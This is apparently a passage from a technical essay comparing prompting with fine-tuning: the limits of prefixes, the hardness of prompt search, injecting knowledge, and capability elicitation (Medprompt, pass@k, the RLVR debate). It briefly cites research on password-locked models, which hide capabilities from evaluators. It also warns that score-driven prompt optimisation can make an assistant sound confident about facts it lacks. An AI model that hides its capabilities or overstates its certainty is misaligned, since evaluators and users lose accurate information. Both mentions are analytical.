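Prefix-tuning puts trained vectors in front of the request at every layer, not just at the input. In experiments on summarising text and describing tables, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports significantly lower scores when only the input vectors are trained. Scores rose with the number of vectors up to about 200 for summaries and 10 for tables, then fell slightly. Every hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix. So if no prefix can make a model do something, no hard prompt can either, which is why several proofs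 about limits concern prefixes or soft prompts.

### Inside one attention layer

In an attention layer, each token i gives a score s_ij to every token j that it can read. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at token i is the weighted average of vectors v_j computed from those tokens:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

t_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

Now put one prompt token, numbered 0, in front of the request. The scores among the request's own tokens stay the same, so the numerators don't change, but every denominator at token i gains the same extra term, exp(s_i0). If the prompt token receives weight a_i, the weights and the output become

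A′_ij = (1 − a_i) · A_ij

t′_i = a_i · v₀ + (1 − a_i) · t_i

Suppose the layer gives "annual", "plan" and "refund" the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prompt token takes half of the total weight. The three weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Annual" still has twice the weight of "plan", and no prompt can reverse their order within this layer, though fine-tuning can because it changes the scores that determine the weights.

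The rest of the prompt's effect is the added term a_i · v₀, which Petrov and colleagues call a bias. With a single prompt token, the bias always points in the same direction, and the request affects only its strength. A longer prompt adds a mixture of several vectors, which can differ between requests but hardly did in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined. The mixture probably varies more with a 10,000-token text prompt, since requests about refunds and passwords can draw on different passages. A longer prompt still doesn't change the attention ratios among the request's own tokens.

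Petrov and colleagues show the effect in a very small model. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while training a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to give most weight to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the largest.

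### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example of failure. Two requests have different first tokens and the same last token, and the model has to produce a particular output at the last token of each.

The problem can be simplified to two dimensions. Suppose the attention output at the shared token is (0, 0) for the first request and (0, 1) for the second, and we want a prompt that moves the first to (1, 0) and the second to (−1, 1). By the formula above, each new output lies on the straight line between the old output and the prompt's own contribution, u. Both requests have the same u, because it depends only on the prompt and the token they share. The first move requires u to have a y-coordinate of 0, and the second requires it to be 1. No point satisfies both conditions, so no prompt,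 even an infinitely long one, can produce both moves.

The full proof also covers the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector separately after attention. It assumes some conditions on the weights and enough dimensions in the vectors to arrange the two examples. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part solves the problem easily, because the two attention outputs differ and it can learn to treat them differently. In experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, making soft prompts longer stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length, while fine-tuning and LoRA reduced it almost to zero.

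Wang and colleagues prove that prompting can't make some transformers fit two examples, but they also prove that soft prompts can make a large, purpose-built transformer approximate any function in a broad class of functions whose outputs don't change too abruptly. The transformer's weights store a finite list of functions, and the prompt selects one.

They leave open how to extend the two-example construction to several layers. Their result for deeper networks concerns each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, each of which computes a change and adds it to its input. It assumes that the changes a part computes for any two different inputs differ by less than the inputs do, so they can't cancel the difference between the inputs. Such a network can't map different inputs to the same output vector, with or without a prompt of limited size. This matters less for a deployed model, where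 the right token only has to have the highest probability.

### Deeper networks and written working

The fixed ratios hold within one layer. In the next layer, the score between tokens i and j is a product of the form t_i · H · t_j, where H is a matrix fixed by the weights. With the prompt, both vectors already contain some of v₀. Multiplying out gives the original score, scaled down, plus a constant and two further terms, of which one depends only on token i and the other only on token j. The last of these is

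a_i · (1 − a_j) · v₀ · H · t_j

A prompt can add terms that are large for some tokens and small for others, making the second layer give more weight to, say, any token that names a subscription plan. Fine-tuning is still more flexible, because changing H can alter how any pair of tokens interact, whereas each term a prompt adds depends on the content of only one token. Modern models have dozens of layers with non-linear steps in between, and nobody has worked out exactly what a prompt can do across all of them.

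Petrov and colleagues wrote in their October 2023 abstract that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In April 2024, they softened "cannot" to "may not be able to". They had left open whether a prefix could make a pretrained transformer approximate any function, and took up that question in a second paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). The positive results on this question are for transformers with suitable weights, so they don't settle what a prompt can do with an ordinary trained model.

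The derivation above keeps the request's tokens fixed, but a prompt can loosen the limits further by getting the model to write intermediate steps, which it can read when producing later ones. In *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt as selecting which information the model carries from its internal state into each written step. A generic "think step by step" leaves this selection to the model, which may choose badly. They report that searching for the best prompt can improve results on reasoning tasks by more than 50%.

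### Selecting and combining what training left behind

Prompts can do little within a layer, but they work well in practice because they can select among tasks the model has already learned. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task was wanted, so the model got each right only about a quarter of the time. Trained prefixes raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%, depending on the task. The weights already supported all four tasks, and the bias from the prefix was enough to select one.

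Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten vectors reached 93% on sorting up and then adding one, which the model had never seen as a single task. The prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each number occurs in the list. Having too few trainable parameters does not fully explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%.

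*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of what a prompt can do. It treats a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task it might face and updates those probabilities as it processes text. A prompt acts as evidence that can raise the probability of a task from the model's training, but for some target tasks no prompt is enough and the weights have to be changed.

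Suppose a model is trained only on flips of two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After a prompt with a long run of mostly heads, it predicts heads at 80%, which is correct for the 80% coin. No prompt makes it predict a fair coin properly. With an empty prompt it predicts heads at 50%, but after a single head its prediction rises to 68%, because the head is evidence for the 80% coin. Training on fair coins would fix this.

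These experiments used tiny models. A commercial language model has learned so many tasks that a prompt can get much useful work out of it by selecting and combining them, and it is hard to predict which tasks can't be done this way.

### Finding the best hard prompt

Even when a good prompt exists, an optimiser has to find it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so a method that always found it quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. The result covers prompts whose length is at most a polynomial in the length of the answers, such as ten times that length or its square.

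The proof turns a logic puzzle into a prompt search. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Yu and colleagues give each variable its own token and construct a transformer that treats a token's presence in the prompt as "true". They set the weights so that each token of the answer becomes probable only if the corresponding condition holds. A prompt that produces the whole answer therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, so finding such a prompt is at least as hard as solving the puzzle, even for one request with one answer.

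Like most hardness results, this one is about the worst case. The proof uses weights built to encode a difficult puzzle, and a trained model may be much easier to search. Yu and colleagues also point out that the result applies only to finding the best possible prompt. GEPA or a plain random search could still find a good one, but the company has no general, efficient way to check how much better the best prompt would be.

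They also prove that hard prompts are incomplete. For some sets of requests, no transformer of the kind they study can produce every possible set of answers with low error using prompts of polynomial length. The difficulty comes from answers of unlimited length, and if the answers have a maximum length, a transformer designed around the requests can do this with suitable prompts.

Qiu and colleagues' transformer can compute any function, and Yu and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to different assumptions. Two differences probably matter most. Qiu and colleagues use hardmax attention, which can ignore irrelevant text completely, while softmax always gives it some weight. They also let the model write out its working before the answer.

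### Prompts much shorter or longer than the answer

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer can do little to reduce the model's average error per token, measured as the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. As the answer grows, a short prompt makes up less of the text that the attention layers average over, so its influence on later tokens fades.

The result is easy to overinterpret, because a prompt can have a negligible effect on the average error per token and still determine whether an answer is correct. Suppose a short instruction raises the probability of a correct 1,000-token answer from 0.1% to 90%. The total error falls by ln 900, or about 6.8, which is less than 0.007 per token. The effect on correctness can be this large because the prompt may only need to change a few early choices. The theorem also applies only to answers above a certain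 length, which depends on the model's weights and which nobody has calculated for a deployed model.

If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model can give the same answer to every request. Yu and colleagues prove this for requests that have the same length and the same last token, with answers longer than the requests. If all tokens received equal attention, a 500-token request would get 4.8% of the attention after a 10,000-token prompt and 0.05% after a million-token prompt.

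Trained models don't weight tokens equally, though. If each token of the request has an attention score 10 higher than each token of the prompt, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. The 500-token request then receives 92% of the attention even after a million prompt tokens. The gap in scores has a maximum in any fixed model, so the request's share must eventually shrink toward zero as the prompt grows, but this could happen far beyond any context window in use. How much accuracy real models lose on long prompts has to be measured.

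Yu and colleagues show that some transformers avoid both difficulties when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. They also tested prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from the 2023 to 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The "linear" prompt was a hint for the specific problem, about a tenth as long as its solution. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems.

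| Problems solved out of 90, one attempt each | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints came from the solutions and kept their core idea, so the third row mainly shows that it helps to be told how to solve a problem. A prompt of the same length without the idea would have been a fairer test. With all 90 hints in the prompt, models sometimes used the method meant for a different problem, but they still solved many more problems than with no prompt, so the long prompt did not make them give the same answer to every request. The first two rows have identical numbers, even when each model gets ten attempts, which is odd because random sampling alone would normally shift such counts by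 a problem or two.

### How many tasks a prompt needs

Yu and colleagues also bound how far a prompt can overfit, measured as the difference between the share of N sampled tasks that it solves and the share it solves in general. For prompts of up to L tokens and a vocabulary of T, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ( √(8 · L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ)) ) / √N

To keep the gap constant, N has to grow roughly in proportion to L. This follows from the counting argument, because more tokens allow more possible prompts, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the sample by chance.

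For the support assistant, with L = 10,000 and T = 100,000, about 92 million tasks are needed to keep the gap below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A 1,000-token prompt still needs about 9 million. No company has a test set that large, so in practice the formula provides no guarantee for such prompts.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the linear growth is unavoidable in the worst case. By their formula, a 19-token prompt can solve all 50 sampled tasks but fewer than 10% of tasks in general. The proof uses a transformer whose weights are constructed so that each prompt encodes which 50 tasks to get right. An ordinary model doesn't treat its instructions this way, and optimisers write mostly readable advice. The research agent mentioned earlier still improved on its held-out set, although its prompts were thousands of words long and the search used only 48 tasks.

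The bound is loose because it covers every possible text of a given length, nearly all of it gibberish, while a search tries perhaps a hundred prompts. If the company writes 100 prompts without looking at its 500 validation tasks, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that all 100 scores are within about 9 points of their true values, however long the prompts are. GEPA doesn't quite meet this condition, because it uses validation scores to decide which prompts to revise. Testing only the final prompt on 500 held-out tasks avoids this problem and reduces the margin to about 6 points.

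## Knowledge and skills that are not in the weights

Models solved many more competition problems when the prompt included Yu and colleagues' hints. This result fits poorly with the common rule of thumb that a prompt can bring out what the weights hold but can't add knowledge. The rule is true of only some of the things a model can lack.

### Facts, procedures and skills

Suppose the company behind the support assistant released a desktop app last month. Customers ask how many devices one licence covers, and the assistant guesses, because the app came out after the model's training ended. The assistant lacks a fact, that a licence covers five devices, and one sentence in the prompt supplies it.

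Customers who cancel an annual plan want to know how much they will get back. To calculate the refund, the company divides the price by twelve, multiplies by the number of unused months and deducts a $10 fee. Someone can write these steps down as a procedure.

Other customers paste in an error log of several thousand lines and ask what went wrong. An experienced engineer can often tell, but couldn't put that ability into a few pages of instructions. People acquire skills like this mostly through practice.

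To use the fact, the model only has to find the sentence among the prompt's 10,000 tokens and connect it with the question. To use the refund procedure, it also has to carry out every step correctly, so the procedure helps only if the model can already do arithmetic and read dates. For the error logs, the company can add a troubleshooting guide and some worked cases, but the model still has to generalise from them to a log that matches none of them. Whether written instructions are enough depends on the model. A model that can work digit by digit can follow a written procedure for multiplying two long numbers, but a weaker model that keeps losing its place needs practice more than a better description.

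A prompt optimiser also needs a source for the facts it adds to a prompt. It can't write "five devices" unless it gets the number from outside or guesses it correctly.

### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared two ways of giving a model new facts. One was retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and puts them in the prompt. The other was fine-tuning the model on the documents. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions they wrote about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made a similar comparison using over 10,000 questions about events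 in 2024, each requiring the model to combine several facts. They also tried fine-tuning on questions and answers.

| Accuracy of Mistral 7B | Ovadia and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the texts | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the texts in several paraphrases | 58.8% | – |
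| Fine-tuned on questions about the texts | – | 81.3% |

In the first comparison, reading the passages raised accuracy by 39 points, while fine-tuning on the texts raised it by 2. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%. It also made Mistral slightly worse at using retrieved passages, as its accuracy with both methods was 81.0%.

The fine-tuned model's lead in the last row, where it scored 81.3%, probably isn't only due to the facts it learned. Yang and colleagues trained it on questions that one language model had written and tested it on questions that another had written from the same event descriptions. It therefore learned about the events and also got a lot of practice at picking the right option, which the model with retrieval did not. The same treatment raised Mistral's accuracy on an older set of school-science questions from about 35% to about 80%, and the model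 is unlikely to have learned that much science from the training questions. A fairer test would give retrieved passages to a model that had also practised the question format.

Training on plain text adds so little partly because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned small models on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Asked to complete "The capital of X is", the main model was right 99.5% of the time. Given the same request as a list item, "- Capital of X:", it was never right, and four times as much training didn't help. A second model first saw other countries' capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogue, and then had the same training as the main model. It was right 97.7% of the time on the list form, which neither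 stage of its training had used.

The first model's weights did contain the capitals. In a related run that also covered currencies, founders and other facts, changing the end of the list request from a colon to "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. The rule of thumb holds here because the new wording added no information about any country. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for fine-tuning. Training on examples about some subjects taught a model a new way to retrieve facts it already held, which also worked for subjects left out of the fine-tuning.

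### Drawing conclusions from new facts

A support assistant needs to combine facts from its prompt, not only repeat them. If the prompt says that the Pro plan includes everything in the Basic plan, and that the Basic plan includes email support, the assistant should tell a Pro customer that she has email support.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset describes two groups of fictional celebrities. The name always comes before the description in the first group, while the second group appears in both orders, in separate examples. The test asks for the names that match descriptions from the first group. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt and almost always wrong after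 fine-tuning, when it preferred names that had appeared after descriptions in training, whatever the question. Training probably strengthened only the step from name to description, while a model with the text in its prompt can go from either one to the other.

The prompt also did better on syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements. Its lead was moderate on a larger set of facts about 110 categories with nonsense names, and it nearly vanished for categories about which the model had seen only one fact. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the accuracy of the model that read the dataset. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The ability to use text in a prompt depends on the weights, and small models have less of it.

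Fine-tuning can match prompting if the training data already includes the relevant inferences. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the whole dataset, write out reversals and other inferences, and add them to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked as well as prompting, and in many cases better. But whoever prepares the data has to anticipate the kinds of question users will ask.

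In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out what it recalled before answering. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and it carried over to a second set of facts that the reasoning training hadn't used. On pure reversals, where the model is given a description and must recall the name, accuracy stayed well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. In one successful attempt, the model was asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It named fictional celebrities one after another, recalled each one's description and rejected those that didn't match. This turns a backward question into a series of forward ones, but it fails if the right name never comes up or the model misremembers a description.

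Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model hallucinate more (state more falsehoods as if they were true). Gekhman and colleagues studied this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that a model hallucinates more when new facts make up a larger share of its fine-tuning data. A prompt avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights.

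Newer methods are narrowing the gap. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a separate network to turn a document into a small set of added weights in under a second. On a reading-comprehension test, a model with these weights and no document reached 82.5% of the score it got with the document in its prompt. This is much better than ordinary fine-tuning and takes a fraction of the work, but putting the document in the prompt still works better.

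### Manuals that entered through the feedback

The support company can type in the number of devices because its staff know it. An optimiser has to get such information during the search, and an experiment in *GEPA* shows one way it can.

An agent based on GPT-4o had to write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip, for a neural processing unit (NPU) that AMD had only recently introduced. GPT-4o had probably seen little code for this chip in training. The agent had up to ten attempts at each kernel and saw compiler errors and speed measurements after each attempt. The score was vector utilisation, roughly the share of the chip's capacity for processing many numbers at once that the kernel used.

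| How the agent wrote the kernels | Mean vector utilisation |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts with compiler errors and measurements | 4.25% |
| The same, with passages retrieved from technical manuals | 16.33% |
| The same, with retrieval and a prompt from MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
| GEPA, without retrieval when the agent runs | 30.52% |
| One prompt from GEPA, without retrieval when the agent runs | 26.85% |

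GEPA's search for a better prompt used the manuals, though the agent had no access to them while it worked. When a kernel failed, the feedback function used the error message to look up relevant sections of the manuals and passed them to the reflection model. For example, if a kernel calls a function that doesn't exist on the chip, the lookup finds the page listing the real functions, and the reflection model adds the name of the right one to the prompt. The agent then has that information in later runs without any lookup.

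GPT-4o probably needed more than the right instructions to write good kernels, although the first and last rows of the table alone might suggest otherwise. With ten attempts and the compiler's error messages, the agent's existing skill got it to 4.25%. Adding passages from the manuals, with no prompt search, almost quadrupled that figure, so the manuals contained information that GPT-4o lacked. GEPA's prompt could do without retrieval because the search had already added material from the manuals.

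GPT-4o also needed latent programming skill to turn a page of a manual into working code. GEPA and plain retrieval both had the manuals, so GEPA probably did better because its search picked out the passages that prevented the most failures and carried lessons from one kernel to the next.

The figures can't show how much of GEPA's gain came from the manuals and how much from going over many failures. Running GEPA with the same compiler errors but no manuals would separate the two. The search also used the same kernel tasks on which the result was scored. This was deliberate, since the aim was to find the best possible kernels for those tasks, but it means 26.85% doesn't estimate how well the prompt would do on new tasks. The higher figure of 30.52% appears to take the best kernel found for each task, whichever prompt produced it. *GEPA* describes these results as early, and they come from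 one model that is now old.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Translating into an unfamiliar language is closer to a skill than to knowledge. A grammar book explains how the language works, but reading one isn't enough to speak it.

The MTOB benchmark (Machine Translation from One Book), which Tanzer and colleagues published in 2024, tests how well a model can translate Kalamang using a 500-page description of its grammar. Linguists had documented the language only recently, and models had not seen it in training. When Google introduced Gemini 1.5, whose context window could hold the entire book, translating Kalamang became a well-known demonstration of what long prompts can do. The model seemed to have learned the language by studying its grammar.

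The book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated these and the book's word pairs from the explanations, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one part at a time. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words it shared with a reference translation.

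| What the prompt contained | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the translated sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few similar sentences for each word of the request | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

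The translated sentences and word pairs did as well as the whole book for translation from Kalamang into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but only 0.7 points higher when the sentences came with word-by-word analyses. About 800 words of well-chosen examples scored higher than the whole book in one direction and within a point of it in the other.

The explanations alone doubled the score in both directions. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the Kalamang words in the explanations. Across all their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. The word list supports this reading, because it contains no grammar and is about a ninth as long as the explanations, but still did better.

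However, Aycock and colleagues told the model to put its translation on the first line and ignored everything after that, so it couldn't work anything out in writing first. Looking up a verb, finding the rule for its ending and then fixing the word order takes several steps, and models are much better at applying a procedure when they can write the steps down. The book was also written for linguists rather than learners. A current reasoning model with time to work might therefore get more out of the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in 2024.

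Grammar did help a little in a more compact form. Aycock and colleagues wrote a prompt from a database of standard grammatical features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Adding this prompt to the translated sentences gave the best results for distinguishing genuine Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, by up to 3 points, but made no consistent difference to translation.

A 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, fine-tuned on the same sentences for about an hour, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Into English it scored 28.6, well behind Gemini. More examples helped both approaches. With the word list and 400 further sentence pairs in the prompt, Gemini reached 46.6 into English. From Nepali, which was in its training data, Gemini scored about 65 with no help in the prompt. The two test sets differ, so the comparison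 is rough, but it suggests that even a very full prompt was less effective than learning the language in training.

### Examples and practice

Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented kind of mathematics, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. Its rules turn 35ˣ · sin(x) into sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x). Gemini saw solved examples but not the rules, and was tested on combinations of functions that the examples didn't include. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, results from fine-tuning kept improving while those from prompting stayed about level.

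This result would be expected if reading examples quickly shows a model what the task is, while getting good at it takes practice. The experiment was exploratory, and its score gave credit for answers that merely resembled the right one. But the result agrees with Petrov and colleagues' work, in which small transformers learned to count the numbers in a list through LoRA but not through a prefix of the same size. A prompt that stated the rules might well have done better, since the complete set fits in two small tables and the model could then have followed a written procedure.

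### What a prompt can add

A prompt can add facts that a model's weights lack. Mistral 7B's weights held nothing about the events of autumn 2023, but the model answered seven out of eight questions about them when the prompt included the right passages. A prompt can also add a procedure, if someone can write it down and the model can carry it out. Knowledge added this way is in the text rather than the model, and it is lost when the company deletes the prompt. But a customer who asks about the licence gets the right answer whether it comes from the prompt or the weights.

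The claim is closer to being true of the search for a prompt. Everything in an optimised prompt comes from the starting prompt, the training tasks, the feedback or the model that does the rewriting. If the rewriting model is stronger than the fixed model, it can add facts from its own weights, so the prompt may contain knowledge that the company never supplied. Without a source of that knowledge, the optimiser can only find what scores well by trial and error.

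An optimiser can guess a missing fact from pass/fail scores when there are few possibilities. Suppose a licence covers five devices, and the judge has the correct terms but returns only "pass" or "fail". An optimiser that tries one device, then two, then three will reach five on the fifth attempt. If the missing fact is an eight-digit part number, the same approach takes about 50 million attempts on average. A judge that also writes down the correct number supplies it in a single rollout. GEPA's written feedback can therefore speed up the search and also bring in facts that a bare score would practically never reveal.

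Rewording a prompt can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and everything the search draws on, except by a lucky guess. Adding text that contains the missing fact or procedure helps to the extent that the model can understand and apply it. The evidence on missing skills is thinner and suggests that they require training, although worked examples can partly help.

For the new desktop app, the company should therefore write the licence terms into the prompt, or give the judge access to the product documentation and have it quote the relevant passage when it marks a reply down. If the company only runs the optimiser for longer against a score with no explanation, the assistant will probably learn to sound more confident about a number it still doesn't have.

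## Testing whether a capability is absent or only unprompted

The company knows why the support assistant had to guess about the new desktop app, but not why it has trouble with long error logs. Suppose the staff give it 50 old logs of errors whose causes engineers have already found, and it doesn't name the right cause for any of them. The assistant could lack the skill, or the prompt could have failed to bring it out.

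A few successes would have been much more informative than the fifty failures. If the assistant had traced even five of the faults, without guessing and without being given the causes in its prompt, that would have shown that the model can trace at least some faults. If the logs are typical, the staff can be 95% confident that the assistant traces fewer than about 6% of such faults with the prompt they used. That figure doesn't cover prompts they haven't tried.

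*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The distinction matters to anyone asking whether a capability is already in the model's weights, but a company that only wants good answers can ignore it and put missing facts in the prompt.

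The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a test and the score it could get with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because the best possible score is unknown. But if someone finds a better method, the gap must have been at least as large as the improvement.

### Medprompt and its sequel

Shortly after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, researchers at Microsoft tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 81.4%, below the 86.5% scored by Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine. In November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% without medical fine-tuning. GPT-4 therefore hadn't needed medical training to close the earlier gap.

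The Medprompt procedure first has GPT-4 write a step-by-step solution to every question in a training set, and discards the solutions that reach a wrong answer. For each new question, software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their solutions. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is taken as final. Medprompt therefore combines a better prompt with repeated sampling.

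The step-by-step solutions contributed 3.4 points, and the examples and the vote contributed 2.2 points each, but these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. In a separate comparison with fixed examples and no vote, solutions written by GPT-4 gave 86.9%, against 83.8% for solutions written by medical experts. To check for overfitting, Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each of their nine datasets until the end. The average score was 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest.

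The knowledge behind these answers probably came mostly from GPT-4's weights, because the model wrote the explanations itself. But the training questions came with correct answers, some of which may have supplied a useful fact.

A follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), notes that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version than the one that scored 81.4%. Some of the gain of almost nine points may come from the newer model. The follow-up also tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. On a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, it scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead.

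Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and on the other datasets examples made little difference or hurt. An evaluator who reused Medprompt's examples on o1-preview would have underestimated it. A more detailed task description helped slightly, while voting over several answers helped on every dataset, as did telling the model to reason for longer. Newer models may respond differently, but these results are a good reason to try several kinds of prompt on each new model, including a very plain one.

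### Counting rare successes

A model may solve a problem so rarely that a single attempt usually misses it. To detect this, researchers draw k answers to the same problem and count it as solved if any of them is correct. The resulting score is pass@k. If each independent answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance that 100 answers are all wrong is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. An evaluator who draws only one answer will probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem, even though 100 draws would probably include a correct answer.

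The calculation applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves 2% of the problems in a test and never solves the others, its average success rate is 2% and its pass@100 is also 2%. The success rate on each problem is therefore worth checking as well as the average.

A high pass@k doesn't mean that users will get good answers. Someone who already knows the solution can spot the correct answer among 100 attempts, but the support company would need a judge to pick it out for every customer.

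Guessing also raises pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. An unreliable checker has a similar effect. If it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that never solves the problem still has a 63% chance of appearing to solve it within 100 attempts. This matters less for computer programs, because a wrong program seldom passes a thorough set of tests by luck.

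### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answers. RLVR has greatly improved scores on reasoning tests. The dispute is over whether the trained model mostly gives answers that the base model (the model before RLVR) already gave occasionally, which would make the training a form of elicitation, or solves problems that the base model could not, which would mean the training added an ability.

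Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely but loses some of the rarer ones.

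They checked whether the base model was only guessing by reading its solutions to the 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though guessing is of little use in programming. The base models had no worked examples in their prompts for the mathematics tests, so a better prompt might have raised their scores and strengthened the conclusion.

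Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so they counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They assessed many more solutions than Yue and colleagues could read by hand, but relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They checked this judge against their own reading, but it could still have wrongly rejected more of the base model's answers, which are often untidy. Any mistakes it made would also add up over 1,024 attempts.

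### Gains that the average hides

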